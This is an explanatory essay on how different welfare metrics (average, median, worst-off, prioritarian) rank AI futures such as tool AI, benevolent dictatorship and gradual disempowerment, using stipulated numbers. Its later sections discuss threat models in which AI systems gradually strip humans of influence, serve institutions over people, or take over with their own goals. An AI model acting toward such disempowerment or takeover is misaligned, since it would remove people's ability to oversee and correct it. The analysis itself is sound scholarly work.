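# Ranking AI Futures by Median, Average or Worst-Off Welfare, and What It Means for Strategy

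## What does it mean to rank AI futures by welfare?

People who write about artificial intelligence often describe several ways the coming century could go and rank them from best to worst. The ranking depends partly on forecasts of what life would be like in each future. It also depends on a rule for combining billions of people's welfare into one judgment, because almost any future goes better for some people than for others. Economists and philosophers have studied such rules for decades in welfare economics, social choice theory and population ethics, but people who compare AI futures often don't state which rule they are using.

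*Ranking the endgames of AI development* (Herrington, 2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, combines several rules in one list. It sorts the world of one or two centuries from now into twelve "endgames". In the top-ranked future, superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks, follows values that society chose and respects animals and perhaps AI minds. A world without superintelligence ranks third, and one with a superintelligence that obeys only the company or government that made it ranks fifth. "Everyone dies" ranks tenth, above two futures in which AI keeps people alive in misery.

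Herrington built the list from a tree of yes-or-no questions. One asks whether more than half of the people in a future would prefer being alive to being dead. This is in effect a test of the median person because, ties aside, a majority have lives worth living exactly when the person in the middle does. Another asks whether living there would be preferable "on average" to living in 2025, which on its plain reading is a test of the mean. The two tests can give different results. If five people have lives worth −1, −1, −1, 9 and 16, the average is 4.4, but three of the five would rather be dead.

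The tree also includes a question about whether society values the welfare of animals and possibly sentient AIs. This affects the order by changing whose welfare counts, not how it is combined. A future in which superintelligence serves only humans drops to fourth place because factory farms survive in many versions of it. But in the third-placed future, history continues with lesser machines, and its description doesn't include an end to factory farming either, so concern for animals can't fully explain why the human-only future ranks lower. Herrington numbers the futures in *Ranking the endgames of AI development* by "personal preference", described as largely utilitarian and based on the quality of life of the average person. In everyday English, the "average person" can refer to the mean or the typical case.

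The post was meant to catalogue futures, and a mixed standard does little harm for that purpose. The mixed standard starts to matter when someone uses the ranking to argue for a policy.

### Four scenarios

Four futures serve as test cases from here on. In a benevolent dictatorship, one person or a small group rules through an obedient superintelligence and mostly means well. Material life could be very good, but nobody outside the ruling group can remove the rulers if they change their minds. In a tool AI future, people build powerful systems and keep them controllable, with limited autonomy and often a narrow scope. Aaronson and Barak's *Five Worlds of AI* describes a similar future, "Futurama", in which AI changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did and humans still use it as a tool.

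In gradual disempowerment, people lose influence step by step as AI replaces them in the economy, the state and culture. No one has to seize power for this to happen, and many people may live comfortably for a long time. In the last scenario, AI stays at about its late-2026 level, either because governments halt its development or because technical progress stops. Aaronson and Barak also describe a similar scenario, "AI-Fizzle", and say that politics rather than technology might cause it.

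Their "AI-Dystopia" has much the same technology as Futurama, and they think some people might call a future Futurama while others call the same future AI-Dystopia. They compare this to the present, which some people describe by the billions who have escaped poverty and others by the inequality that remains. This matters for ranking because two people can agree on how every person lives and still disagree about whether the whole is good.

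### Welfare, and the assumption that nothing else counts

Welfare means how well a life goes for the person living it. Thornley sets out the usual convention of writing it as a number that is positive for a good life, negative for a bad one, and zero for a life that is neither. In *Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice*, Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1999) measure welfare over a whole lifetime and define it broadly to include health, enjoyment, liberty, autonomy, accomplishment and good relationships.

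That breadth matters because every metric below assumes that only welfare counts, a view economists call welfarism. Freedom then has value only through what it adds to people's lives. These metrics can't capture the objection that a benevolent dictatorship would be wrong even if all its subjects flourished. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) calls welfarism controversial but assumes it in order to compare the rules consistent with it. This report makes the same assumption and questions it in a later section.

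### The metrics

A welfare metric is a rule for ranking futures by the welfare of the people in them. Suppose, for illustration, that a future contains five people, with welfare 1, 4, 4, 9 and 16. Let w₁ to wₙ be the welfare of n people, and s₁ to sₙ the same numbers sorted from lowest to highest.

| Metric | Rule | Formula | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | Add up everyone's welfare | w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ | 34 |
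| Average | Divide the total by the number of people | (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ) / n | 6.8 |
| Median | Take the person in the middle | sₖ, where k is (n + 1)/2 rounded down | 4 |
| Worst-off | Take the lowest welfare | s₁ | 1 |
| Prioritarian (square root) | Take the square root of each person's welfare, then add | √w₁ + √w₂ + … + √wₙ | 1 + 2 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 12 |
| Person-affecting | Add up the welfare of people who already exist | sum of wᵢ over existing people | 34 if all five exist now |

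Total and average welfare always rank two futures the same way when both contain the same number of people, since dividing both totals by the same number can't change which is larger. The rankings can differ when the population sizes differ, as Greaves and Ord (2017) point out in *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology*. Adding a sixth person with welfare 2 to the five above raises the total from 34 to 36 but lowers the average from 6.8 to 6.

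Neither of them reflects how welfare is distributed. Endriss (2010) notes in *Lecture Notes on Fair Division* that a welfare of 101 for one person and 0 for another ranks higher by total welfare than 50 for each.

The median has a different problem. Endriss calls it "blind" to people who are extremely well or extremely badly off. If the best-off person in the example rises from 16 to 1,600, the average jumps to 323.6, while the median stays at 4. Many people will like that, but the median also stays at 4 if the worst-off person drops from 1 to −100, and anyone who adopts it has to accept both results. Manski and Mullahy (2025), in *Utilitarian or Quantile-Welfare Evaluation of Social Welfare?*, see no reason to single out the middle. A planner could instead judge a policy by the welfare of the person a quarter or a tenth of the way up from the bottom. Choosing a lower position expresses a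 stronger aversion to inequality, and the worst-off metric is the limiting case.

The simple form of the worst-off metric, maximin, compares only the lowest welfare in each future. Leximin adds a way to break ties: if the worst-off are equal, compare the next worst-off, and so on upward. It ranks (1, 4, 4, 9, 16) above (1, 3, 50, 50, 50) because the lowest values are equal and the second-lowest is 4 rather than 3. The remaining values don't affect the ranking. The idea comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who applied it to basic goods such as rights and income rather than to welfare. The standard objection is that it gives the worst-off absolute priority. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on prioritarianism, a group of people all have a serious chronic illness, and one of them, slightly worse off than the rest, also gets headaches. A pill can either cure everyone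 else of the illness or stop that one person's headaches from getting slightly worse. Under leximin, the pill should go to the person with headaches, however large the group.

Prioritarianism is a less extreme way to favour the badly off. It applies a function that always rises, but ever more slowly, to each person's welfare and adds the results. With the square root, a three-unit gain from 1 to 4 adds as much to the score as a seven-unit gain from 9 to 16. Many rankings depend on which function is used. Derek Parfit, the philosopher who made the view prominent, discussed a parent choosing between a city, where two children would have welfare 20 and 10, and a suburb, where they would have 25 and 9. The suburb has the higher total, 34 to 30, but Parfit used the case to explain why one might pick the city for the sake of the worse-off child. The suburb still scores higher with the square root,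 by 8 to about 7.6. With a more sharply curved function, such as −1/w, where w is welfare, the city scores higher, but only just. The square root also has no real value for a negative number, so this version can't score a future that contains lives worse than nothing.

As used here, a person-affecting metric restricts whose welfare counts. Greaves and Ord describe the version that counts only people who exist at the time of the decision. If the person whose welfare is 16 in the example is not yet born, the score drops from 34 to 18. Greaves's *Population axiology* quotes Jan Narveson's slogan for the idea behind this metric, that we favour making people happy but are "neutral about making happy people". The impersonal view counts everyone who will ever live, whoever they turn out to be. The choice between the two views makes a very large difference over centuries.

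### Who is better off, and by how much

The metrics also differ in how much one has to know about welfare before using them. By total welfare, the uneven five-person future ranks above one in which all five people have 6, by 34 to 30. Replacing every number with its square root preserves the order of who is better off than whom, but the totals become 12 and about 12.2, so the even future now ranks higher. The median and the worst-off metric rank the even future higher on both scales.

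So the median and worst-off metrics need only ordinal information: who is better off than whom. The total and the average need cardinal information, meaning how much better off. The prioritarian score needs that and more. Add 100 to everyone's welfare in both futures, and the total still favours the uneven one by the same 4 points, while the prioritarian order flips, from 12 against 12.2 to about 51.7 against 51.5. It makes sense only if zero is a real point on the scale, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains. (The total needs a real zero too once population size varies, because whether an extra life adds to it depends on which side of zero that life falls.)

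Finding the person in the middle takes only ordinal information, but that information must include whether one person's life is going better than another's. Kenneth Arrow proved that if such comparisons between people are meaningless and we have only each person's own preference order, no rule for ranking three or more options satisfies a short list of mild conditions.

Still, the median's lighter demand is a practical advantage, as an example from health economics shows. Manski and Mullahy reanalysed a survey in which 1,200 people in the UK valued states of ill health by saying how much lifetime they would trade to avoid them. Some respondents rated the worst states as worse than death, but the survey allowed ratings only moderately below it. The mean therefore depends on an assumption about how bad those states really are, and analysts have commonly used a statistical model in which the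 answers follow a bell curve. The median doesn't depend on such an assumption unless at least half the answers are at the lowest value the survey allowed. Across 102 health states, the mean and the median sometimes produced different rankings.

AI futures raise the same problem on a larger scale. It is already hard to judge whether the median person under a superintelligent ruler would be better off than the median person today. Computing an average also requires estimating the welfare of the most extreme lives in that world, and the result may depend on that estimate. The median avoids this difficulty by ignoring those lives, which makes it a poor measure for anyone whose main worry is what might happen to the people living them.

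### Scenarios and strategies

A scenario is a way the world may turn out. A strategy is a course of action that makes some scenarios more likely and others less likely. If every action led with certainty to one outcome, a ranking of outcomes would also rank the actions, as Blackorby and colleagues note. When outcomes are uncertain, ranking actions also requires probabilities and a rule for weighing a chance of a good outcome against a chance of a bad one.

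Suppose future X scores 10 on a person's preferred metric and future Y scores 7. An attempt at X succeeds two times in three and otherwise ends in a disaster that scores −20, so its expected score is 0. If Y is available for certain, that person should aim for Y even though they rank X first. Benevolent dictatorship is a familiar example. Someone can think it the best of all outcomes and still oppose every attempt to set one up, because too many attempts would end with the wrong dictator.

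Expected score is only one way to rank gambles over outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on prioritarianism stresses that the same ranking of outcomes is compatible with several rankings of gambles, and prioritarians in particular disagree about which to use.

The probabilities are the weakest part of any such calculation for AI. The forum post *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* (the "x" stands for "existential") notes that neither experts nor forecasters have predicted AI developments reliably, and recommends that researchers test strategies against a range of scenarios. Herrington also saw the gap between the two kinds of ranking. When a commenter asked what could move humanity from one endgame to another, Herrington replied that working out how to shift probability between them was probably a good next step.

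## Can the choice of metric alone change the order?

The choice of metric alone can change the order, as a small example shows. The example specifies how everyone lives in each of the four scenarios, which leaves no facts to disagree about, and then scores the same futures with each metric. *Prioritarianism in Practice* (Adler and Norheim, 2022) describes a similar procedure for judging government policy.

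The example divides the people alive today into five equal groups and gives everyone in a group the same welfare. Everyone survives in all four scenarios and nobody new is born, so the total, the average and the person-affecting metric give the same order. That leaves four metrics that can give different orders.

All the welfare levels are stipulations. They show how the metrics behave and estimate nothing.

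| Scenario | Welfare of the five groups | Average | Median | Worst-off | Prioritarian (square root) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen AI | 1, 4, 4, 9, 16 | 6.8 | 4 | 1 | 12 |
| Tool AI | 9, 9, 16, 16, 16 | 13.2 | 16 | 9 | 18 |
| Benevolent dictatorship | 4, 16, 25, 25, 25 | 19 | 25 | 4 | 21 |
| Gradual disempowerment, no transfers | 1, 1, 9, 25, 100 | 27.2 | 9 | 1 | 20 |

### Why the groups might fare this way

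The frozen future reuses the five figures from the previous section and represents a world much like today's, including its inequality. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which weighs faster growth from AI against the risk of extinction, describes a future without transformative AI as "more of the same", with a small to moderate rise in growth. The estimates behind that description are for narrow AI, so they may understate what AI at its late-2026 level could add once firms have fully adopted it, and the example does not adjust for this.

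If powerful AI arrives and people stay in charge of it, *The Economics of p(doom)* expects growth to be faster but not explosive, because slow human decisions delay everything that depends on them. Human work then stays scarce and so tends to be well paid, which is a reason to put the bottom groups in the tool AI future at 9. The top group stays at 16, on the assumption that people who are already comfortable gain little from more of the same things.

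In the dictatorship, a superintelligence makes most people far better off than tool AI would. *Ranking the endgames of AI development* notes that life under an AI that obeys its creators depends on what those creators value. Rulers who mostly mean well may still exclude some people, such as political opponents or followers of a religion the rulers dislike, and the example gives that group a score of 4. The rulers themselves don't appear in the table because each group contains about 1.6 billion people, and a ruling circle is far too small to affect the numbers.

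Disempowerment has the most unequal profile. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) argues that the share of income going to AI-type capital will gradually rise towards one. Without redistribution, people who own such capital would then receive nearly all income, and people who live on wages would receive very little. Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, model an earlier stage, when most work still pays, and find a milder version of the same pattern. As total output grows in their model, wages fall for workers whom AI can replace, such as translators and routine coders. Wages keep pace with output for doctors and teachers, and grow faster than output for the engineers who build AI. The disempowerment row (1, 1, 9, 25, 100) is much more unequal than that. Its second-lowest group has only 1, compared with 4 in the frozen future.

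### Four metrics, four orders

Disempowerment ranks first by average welfare, followed by the dictatorship, tool AI and the frozen future. By median welfare, the dictatorship ranks first and tool AI second. Disempowerment drops to third because the person in the middle has a welfare of only 9.

The worst-off metric puts tool AI first with 9 and the dictatorship second with 4. The worst-off group has 1 in both the frozen future and disempowerment, so leximin breaks the tie by comparing the next group up. That group has 4 in the frozen future and 1 under disempowerment, so disempowerment comes last. With the square root, the dictatorship comes first by 21 to 20, followed by disempowerment, tool AI and the frozen future.

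So disempowerment ranks first, second, third or last depending on the metric, even though no person's life changes from one metric to the next. Three of the four scenarios rank first on at least one metric.

A reversal occurs when two metrics put two scenarios in opposite orders. Four metrics make six pairs, and so do four scenarios, which gives 36 comparisons to check for reversals. The table shows which scenario in each pair ranks higher under each metric.

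| Choice between | Average | Median | Worst-off | Prioritarian | Reversals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen AI and tool AI | tool AI | tool AI | tool AI | tool AI | 0 |
| Frozen AI and dictatorship | dictatorship | dictatorship | dictatorship | dictatorship | 0 |
| Frozen AI and disempowerment | disempowerment | disempowerment | frozen AI | disempowerment | 3 |
| Tool AI and dictatorship | dictatorship | dictatorship | tool AI | dictatorship | 3 |
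| Tool AI and disempowerment | disempowerment | tool AI | tool AI | disempowerment | 4 |
| Dictatorship and disempowerment | disempowerment | dictatorship | dictatorship | dictatorship | 3 |

The reversals add up to 13. Four metrics can produce at most four reversals on each choice between two scenarios, which happens when they split two against two, so the limit over six choices is 24, not 36. The average and the worst-off metric disagree most often, on four of the six choices, while the average and the square-root score disagree on only one.

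The count depends on the numbers chosen, so it doesn't measure how often metrics disagree about AI. Some of the results are also fragile. Disempowerment leads on average only because of its top group, and if that group's welfare were below 59 instead of 100, the dictatorship would come first. If it were above 121, disempowerment would also overtake the dictatorship on the square-root score, though a more sharply curved function would favor the dictatorship. Anyone who doubts that a life can be four times as good as one at 25, or that such a comparison means anything, has a reason to distrust disempowerment's average and square-root score. The median and the worst-off metric don't depend on how high the top group's welfare is.

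Different metrics also rank options differently in studies of ordinary policy, not only in examples with invented numbers. Adler and Norheim report that, in work on rules that reduce the risk of death, adding up well-being favours giving a unit of risk reduction to a richer person over a poorer one. Giving enough priority to the worse off cancels or reverses that preference. They also report a model of dividing a school's resources among pupils, in which total, prioritarian and leximin rules led to significantly different allocations.

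### What transfers change

Now suppose that under disempowerment the best-off group gives up 64 units of welfare, all of which reach the three worst-off groups, and everything else stays the same. The profile becomes 25, 25, 25, 25, 36. The total is still 136 and the average still 27.2, but the median rises from 9 to 25, the lowest welfare from 1 to 25, and the square-root score from 20 to 26.

Disempowerment now ranks first on every metric, though it ties with the dictatorship on the median. The only three reversals left are between tool AI and the dictatorship. The numbers for both are unchanged, so tool AI still ranks above the dictatorship on the worst-off metric and below it on the other three.

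Smaller transfers can do much less. Jackson and Kanik consider two targets for taxing the workers who gain from AI to support those it replaces. The modest target keeps the replaced workers' consumption at its level before AI. The more ambitious one keeps their share of total output constant, so their consumption grows as fast as the economy. Both targets can be roughly applied to the example by using the frozen future as the baseline and welfare in place of consumption. Moving 3 units from the top group to the second-lowest meets the modest target, since every group then has at least its frozen level. Total welfare under disempowerment is 136 units, four times the frozen total, so meeting the ambitious target means giving every group four times its frozen level.

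| Transfers under disempowerment | Welfare of the five groups | Reversals among the four scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 1, 9, 25, 100 | 13 |
| Enough to restore frozen levels | 1, 4, 9, 25, 97 | 10 |
| Four times every frozen level | 4, 16, 16, 36, 64 | 9 |
| Nearly equal shares | 25, 25, 25, 25, 36 | 3 |

The 3-unit transfer is enough to put disempowerment and the frozen future in the same order on every metric. But even if everyone became four times as well off as in the frozen future, nine reversals would remain, because the order of disempowerment relative to tool AI and the dictatorship, where the lower groups do relatively well, would still depend on the metric. Bringing the count down to three doesn't require nearly equal shares. Moving 39 units from the top group to the three lowest is enough, because it gives 9, 16, 25, 25, 61, and no group is then worse off than the group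 at the same rank in any other scenario.

"Costless" is a strong assumption. It holds in a sense in Jackson and Kanik's model, where people work the same amount whatever the tax, so taxing wages doesn't reduce output. Actual taxes usually discourage some productive activity. But governments transfer money, not welfare, and a given sum normally does more for a poor person than for a rich one, so a real transfer could raise total welfare. Holding the total at 136 assumes that these two effects cancel out. Whether anyone would make such transfers once most people had lost their influence is a separate question.

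The metrics respond differently to transfers because only some of them are sensitive to inequality. According to the Pigou-Dalton principle, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states it, an outcome improves if a better-off person loses some welfare, a worse-off person gains the same amount, the gap between them shrinks and nobody else is affected. Prioritarian rules and leximin satisfy this principle. Such a transfer leaves the total and the average unchanged, and it can even lower the median. If the middle group under disempowerment gave 4 of its 9 units to one of the groups at 1, both would have 5 and the median would fall from 9 to 5. Adler and Norheim report that a review of surveys and experiments found no broad support for the principle among the people questioned.

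In the example above, free redistribution made the metrics agree, but *The Economics of p(doom)* seems to suggest the opposite. It imagines an AI that has taken over and maximises human welfare, and compares three possible aims: total welfare, average welfare, and the welfare of the worst-off person. The three would lead to "vastly different outcomes", particularly if the AI could redistribute consumption freely and control the size of the population.

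Even with a fixed population, *The Economics of p(doom)* contrasts an AI that maximises the average and ignores who gets what with one that helps the worst-off until everyone has the same. This contrast depends on calculating average utility from total consumption. Suppose the AI instead averaged each person's own utility, and that everyone benefits equally from the same consumption and benefits less from each further unit. It would then raise the average by moving consumption from rich to poor until shares were equal, which the worst-off aim also requires. So, for a fixed population, the choice of metric matters most when each option comes with a set distribution, as it does when people compare whole scenarios.

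### When every metric agrees

All four metrics rank both tool AI and the dictatorship above the frozen future. Tool AI ranks higher because no number in its list (9, 9, 16, 16, 16) is lower than the number in the same position in the frozen list (1, 4, 4, 9, 16). Economists call this rank dominance: one distribution dominates another if it is at least as high at every rank, from the worst-off to the best-off, and higher at one or more.

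Two mild principles together imply that a dominant future is better. Under anonymity, it makes no difference which person has which level of welfare, so we can list people's welfare by rank. Under strong Pareto, an outcome is better if it is better for someone and worse for nobody, and we can apply this to the ranked lists. The average, leximin and every prioritarian rule satisfy both principles, so they always rank the dominant future higher. The median satisfies anonymity, but it may stay the same when welfare improves only away from the middle. It can therefore rank two futures equally, as it does for the dictatorship and disempowerment with nearly equal shares, but it never reverses the order. A future that is strictly better at every rank also has a higher median.

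Saposnik (1981), in *Rank-dominance in income distributions*, also proved the converse. Suppose every rule that ignores who is who and never counts a gain as a loss rates one distribution at least as high as another. Then the first distribution must be at least as high at every rank. The proof is about incomes, but the reasoning works for any numbers we can compare between people. If dominance fails, the supposedly better future is worse at some rank, and a rule that looks only at that rank will reverse the order. In the choice between disempowerment and the frozen future, that rank is the second from the bottom.

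Dominance settles two of the six choices in the original example and five of the six after the large transfer. The exception is tool AI against the dictatorship, where tool AI is higher at the lowest rank and the dictatorship is higher at all the others. Reversals require inequality because if everyone within each future had the same welfare, the future with the higher level would dominate. Inequality alone isn't enough, since the frozen and tool AI futures are both unequal and every metric here puts them in the same order. The two lists must also cross, so that each future is higher at some ranks. Even then, these four metrics may give the same order, but some other reasonable-looking rule will give a different one.

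People willing to assume some aversion to inequality can use a less demanding test, generalised Lorenz dominance, which adds up welfare from the worst-off upwards and compares the running totals. *Empirically Implementing a Social Welfare Inference Framework* (Beach and Davidson, 2025) describes it as a blend of dominance and the comparison of inequality. Tool AI's running totals start with 9 and 18 and the dictatorship's with 4 and 20, so they cross and neither future dominates. The test can't rank any of the four pairs that rank dominance left open. The first running total is the welfare of the worst-off and the last is the total for everyone, so the test can't rank two futures when those two metrics disagree.

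Some real comparisons depend less on the choice of metric than this example does. Bishop, Formby and Smith (1993), in *International Comparisons of Welfare and Poverty*, compared real incomes in ten western countries. Rank dominance settled more than half of the pairs, and the less demanding test settled another quarter. Beach and Davidson consider rank dominance useful mainly for distributions many years apart, such as Canadian incomes in 1970 and 2020, because long periods of growth can raise incomes at every rank. If AI raised welfare that broadly, the choice of metric would matter much less for comparisons with a frozen future, but it could still matter a great deal for choices between two futures with advanced AI.

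Even a dominant future can leave some people worse off. In Saposnik's example, two people have incomes of 5 and 3 under one distribution, and 2 and 4 under the alternative. The first distribution dominates because its higher income is larger (5 against 4) and so is its lower income (3 against 2), but the second person would prefer the alternative. Likewise, a translator in the top group of the frozen future might land in one of the groups at 9 under tool AI. Saposnik (1988), in *The distribution of income, incomplete information and the rank and Pareto criteria*, found conditions under which this conflict disappears, because people are uncertain about their own position and judge each distribution by its expected value to them. But someone who translates for a living, or who owns a large stake in an AI company, already has some idea of where they would end up.

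## Is gradual disempowerment bad for the median person?

In the stipulated example, the median person has a welfare of 9 under gradual disempowerment, compared with 4 in the frozen future and 16 with tool AI. Even with these numbers fixed, whether gradual disempowerment is bad for the median person depends on the alternative. The 9 also needs justification, because it assumes that people in the middle keep a decent life once the economy no longer depends on them, and the researchers who named this scenario doubt that they would.

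### Why institutions serve people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they can't run without them. People have some explicit control, for example through voting and consumer choice. They also have less visible leverage, because companies need workers and customers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and cultures need people to pass them on. An institution that depends on people has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and fairly content, even if nobody in charge cares about them.

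AI that can do people's work removes that reason. Wages shrink as a share of income, and businesses cater to whoever still has money to spend. A state that collects its revenue from AI companies, and relies on AI for its administration and policing, has less to fear from a strike or a tax revolt. The nearest existing case is the rentier state, which lives off oil or similar income and so depends less on its citizens' work. But some rentier states pay their citizens generously, so the comparison doesn't show that people whose work is needed less must end up poor.

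In culture, AI produces more and more of what people read and watch, and becomes part of their social lives. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of critical notes posted on a forum, accepts one part of this argument. Until now, a culture that made its members unproductive weakened the group that held it, but that check disappears once groups no longer need human workers.

These changes can reinforce each other. Voters could in principle respond to falling wages by taxing AI companies and sharing out the proceeds. But Kulveit and colleagues point out that people would then rely on the state for their income. The more they depend on transfers, the more they lose if the state stops serving them, and wealthy companies have the means and motive to influence the state.

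The paper also separates relative from absolute disempowerment, the distinction that matters most for the median metric. Someone whose share of world income falls by a factor of a thousand is still richer if the economy grows by more than that, so their welfare may rise even as they lose nearly all their influence. Absolute disempowerment means that people can no longer secure what they need. Kulveit and colleagues think relative disempowerment could lead to absolute disempowerment, because human life takes a lot of land, energy and other resources that AI systems could use for something else, and they consider extinction a plausible result. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is more pessimistic. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, he says humans would be unlikely to survive the process for long.

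Gradual disempowerment requires AI to keep improving throughout the process. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. If mass unemployment or political conflict interrupted that progress, people might still have some bargaining power when it stopped.

### The case that most people would lose little

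The opposing argument starts from how little influence the median person has today. If they quit their job, someone similar takes it. Their purchases don't move prices, and their vote almost never decides an election. They have no say in which technologies arrive or in what a recommendation algorithm shows them. Yet most people find life worthwhile, because they care mainly about family, friends, work and hobbies. If distant humans already make nearly all the decisions that shape their lives, it may not matter much to them when AI systems take over.

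The median person might even gain. If people still receive some of what an AI economy produces, either from assets they own or as transfers, even a tiny fraction could pay for better medicine, more free time and more material comfort than anyone has now. If AI expands into space, a billionth of the resources could support far more people than are alive today. A small human share might also be safer than a large one, since others would have little to gain by taking it.

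This argument depends on three conditions. AI systems must keep respecting human property, or some of them must care enough about people to support them. Competition among AIs must stay limited, because intense competition would eliminate any support for humans who contribute nothing. And no single AI with goals of its own may gain control of everything, since it would have no reason to leave people a share. These are large assumptions, and the last two may conflict, because the competition that prevents one AI from taking over could also keep AIs from being generous to people.

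Commenting on Kulveit's (2025) forum post *Gradual Disempowerment*, Matthew Barnett noted that the aristocracy lost influence as a result of the industrial revolution and that people generally don't regard this as bad. Many descendants of aristocrats live better than their powerful ancestors did, if only because of modern medicine. But aristocrats lost power to other people, whose lives improved as a result. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, pointed out in an interview with Robert Wiblin that the English aristocracy mostly missed out on the new industrial wealth, even though they owned the land and had the political connections. The median person today starts with far fewer advantages than those aristocrats had.

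### One vote and all the votes

The claim about individual influence is mostly right, but it doesn't support the conclusion because it concerns one person losing influence, while gradual disempowerment takes influence from nearly everyone at once.

Suppose n people have equal influence over their institutions, and together this influence improves each person's life by b. If one person gives up their share, everyone's benefit falls by about b/n. With b = 5 and eight billion people, that is less than a billionth of a unit. If everyone gives up their share, each person loses all 5 units. Someone whose own vote makes almost no difference to their life can therefore still lose a great deal if votes stop counting. Similarly, an employee whom a company could replace tomorrow still benefits from the company being unable to replace its whole staff.

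The size of b is an open question, and we can't isolate it using history because rulers without voters still needed farmers and soldiers. According to the Wiblin interview, ordinary people had almost no control over their governments for most of history. That might suggest that b is small, but their labour may have protected them. In the discussion under *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, one commenter observed that even terrible governments have mostly not starved or killed a large fraction of their citizens, and attributed this to people's economic usefulness. If that is correct, history shows how people fare without a vote while their labour is needed, but is much weaker evidence of how they would fare if their labour weren't needed either.

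### Who would receive the income?

The optimistic argument therefore depends on its forecast that the median person will keep receiving an income. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* predicts that nearly all income will eventually go to the owners of AI-type capital, so the median person's income would depend mainly on what they own or can claim through the state.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* agrees that wages will disappear but denies that humanity as a whole must become poor. If AIs earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AIs do earn wages, competition may push their wages down to the cost of running an AI, because it is easy to make more AIs, and governments could tax anything above that. On this view, humans stay in charge of the money and can have trustworthy AI advisers invest it for them.

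The post is just as sceptical about the state. It asks how the few dozen people who run the leading governments and AI companies could lose control against their will if their AI systems do what they want. They would have good advice and a strong motive to keep control, and they would be few enough to strike a deal. Its author can imagine all humans losing power even if AI systems do what people want, but guesses that this is a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals.

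Jan Kulveit replied in the same discussion that this misunderstands large institutions. The person who formally heads a state or corporation often serves it more than they direct it, and AI built for a government might be loyal to the institution rather than to any human in it. The British tax authority still collects revenue in the King's name, but the King has no real say in how it is spent. Another commenter objected that British kings lost their powers through revolt and the threat of it, which looks more like a violent takeover than gradual disempowerment.

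Much of this dispute matters little for the median person, though, because it is about whether a few dozen people at the top keep their power. The post accepts that a state which no longer needs its citizens' labour has less incentive to look after them, and that economic power would probably become highly concentrated. In its most likely scenario, a small number of people own nearly everything. Average welfare could then be very high while the median person's welfare depended on what the owners, or the governments they influence, chose to give away.

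The evidence on who will own AI is thin. One participant in the discussion noted in 2025 that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, which were all private. That barrier is being removed for at least one of them, as Anthropic had filed to sell shares to the public by November 2026. But being allowed to buy shares does little for someone with no savings, and the median person in the world has little saved.

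One proposal in the post would deal with this directly. Governments would tax AI, give everyone some of the proceeds, require them to invest the money and let them spend only the returns. Each person would then have an income that didn't depend on a new political decision every year. Kulveit answered that property rights themselves depend on a state that enforces them. The author replied that people already depend on the state for this, which is true, but they have less to fall back on once wages are gone. Another commenter noted that a worker who loses their savings can still earn a living, while a pensioner who loses their pension may starve.

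The running example gives a rough idea of how secure transfers would have to be. The median under disempowerment was 25 with large transfers and 9 without them. If the transfers last with probability p, the expected median is 9 + 16p, which exceeds tool AI's 16 only if p is above about 44%. If the median person would be left at 1 rather than 9 when transfers fail, the threshold rises to 62.5%. Even in that harsher case, p only has to be above 12.5% for the expected median to exceed the frozen future's 4. Someone who expects AI to stop at today's level if disempowerment is avoided can therefore accept a promise of transfers that is quite unlikely to be kept, while someone who thinks tool AI is achievable should not.

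This calculation gives up one of the median's advantages, since averaging 25 and 9 takes cardinal information.

### What the median permits

We have so far considered how the median person would fare, but not whether a future should be judged by that person's welfare. Wolff considers this in *Mean, Mode and Median Utilitarianism* and concludes that it shouldn't be.

Wolff does find that the median has some advantages: it needs only ordinal comparisons, and it resists "utility monsters", imaginary beings who get so much welfare from resources that maximizing total or average welfare would mean giving them everything. Taking resources from the poor to give to such a being does not change the median, so the median metric provides no reason to do it.

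But because the median doesn't depend on how badly off people below the middle are, maximising it can require sacrificing them. Wolff says of the person just below the median, "They can go hang!" Suppose that pushing both of the groups at 1 down to −50 would raise the middle group from 9 to 10. Maximising the median would require this, even though it would lower the average. A government that wanted to maximise median welfare after AI had replaced most workers would look after people up to the middle of the distribution only if it had no easier way to raise the middle.

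Another problem, which Wolff notes, is that the median rises when people at the bottom die. If the two groups at 1 died and we counted only the survivors, the list would be 9, 25, 100, and the median would rise from 9 to 25. We can prevent this by counting the lifetime welfare of everyone alive at the start. Even then, the median would stay at 9 if the worst-off 40% of humanity died early. The median is therefore a poor warning measure for a scenario in which extinction is one of the main fears, because it can't register a disaster until the harm reaches the middle of the population.

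The median needs only the order of welfare levels, and social choice theory limits which other metrics could manage with that and avoid these faults. Suppose one future gives two people welfare levels of 1 and 16, and another gives them 4 and 9. If only the order matters, we can rescale welfare in any way that preserves it, as long as we use the same scale for everyone. Rescaling can turn this choice into any other where one pair of numbers lies inside the other, so a rule must treat all such choices the same way. If it favours (4, 9), it must always favour the inner pair, so the worst-off person's welfare decides the ranking. If it favours (1, 16), the best-off person's welfare decides. The rule can't call the two futures equal, because it would then have to call (1, 16) equal to (5, 10) as well. That would make (5, 10) equal to (4, 9), even though (5, 10) is better for both people.

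With more people, the deciding rank can instead be one in between. Under a rank dictatorship, one position in the welfare distribution decides every choice between futures that differ at that position. Gevers (1979), in *On Interpersonal Comparability and Social Welfare Orderings*, studied rules of this kind, which compare welfare levels, satisfy both anonymity and strong Pareto, and use other ranks to break ties. So anyone who thinks we can only say who is better off in an AI future, and never by how much, has to pick a rank, but that view gives them no reason to pick the median.

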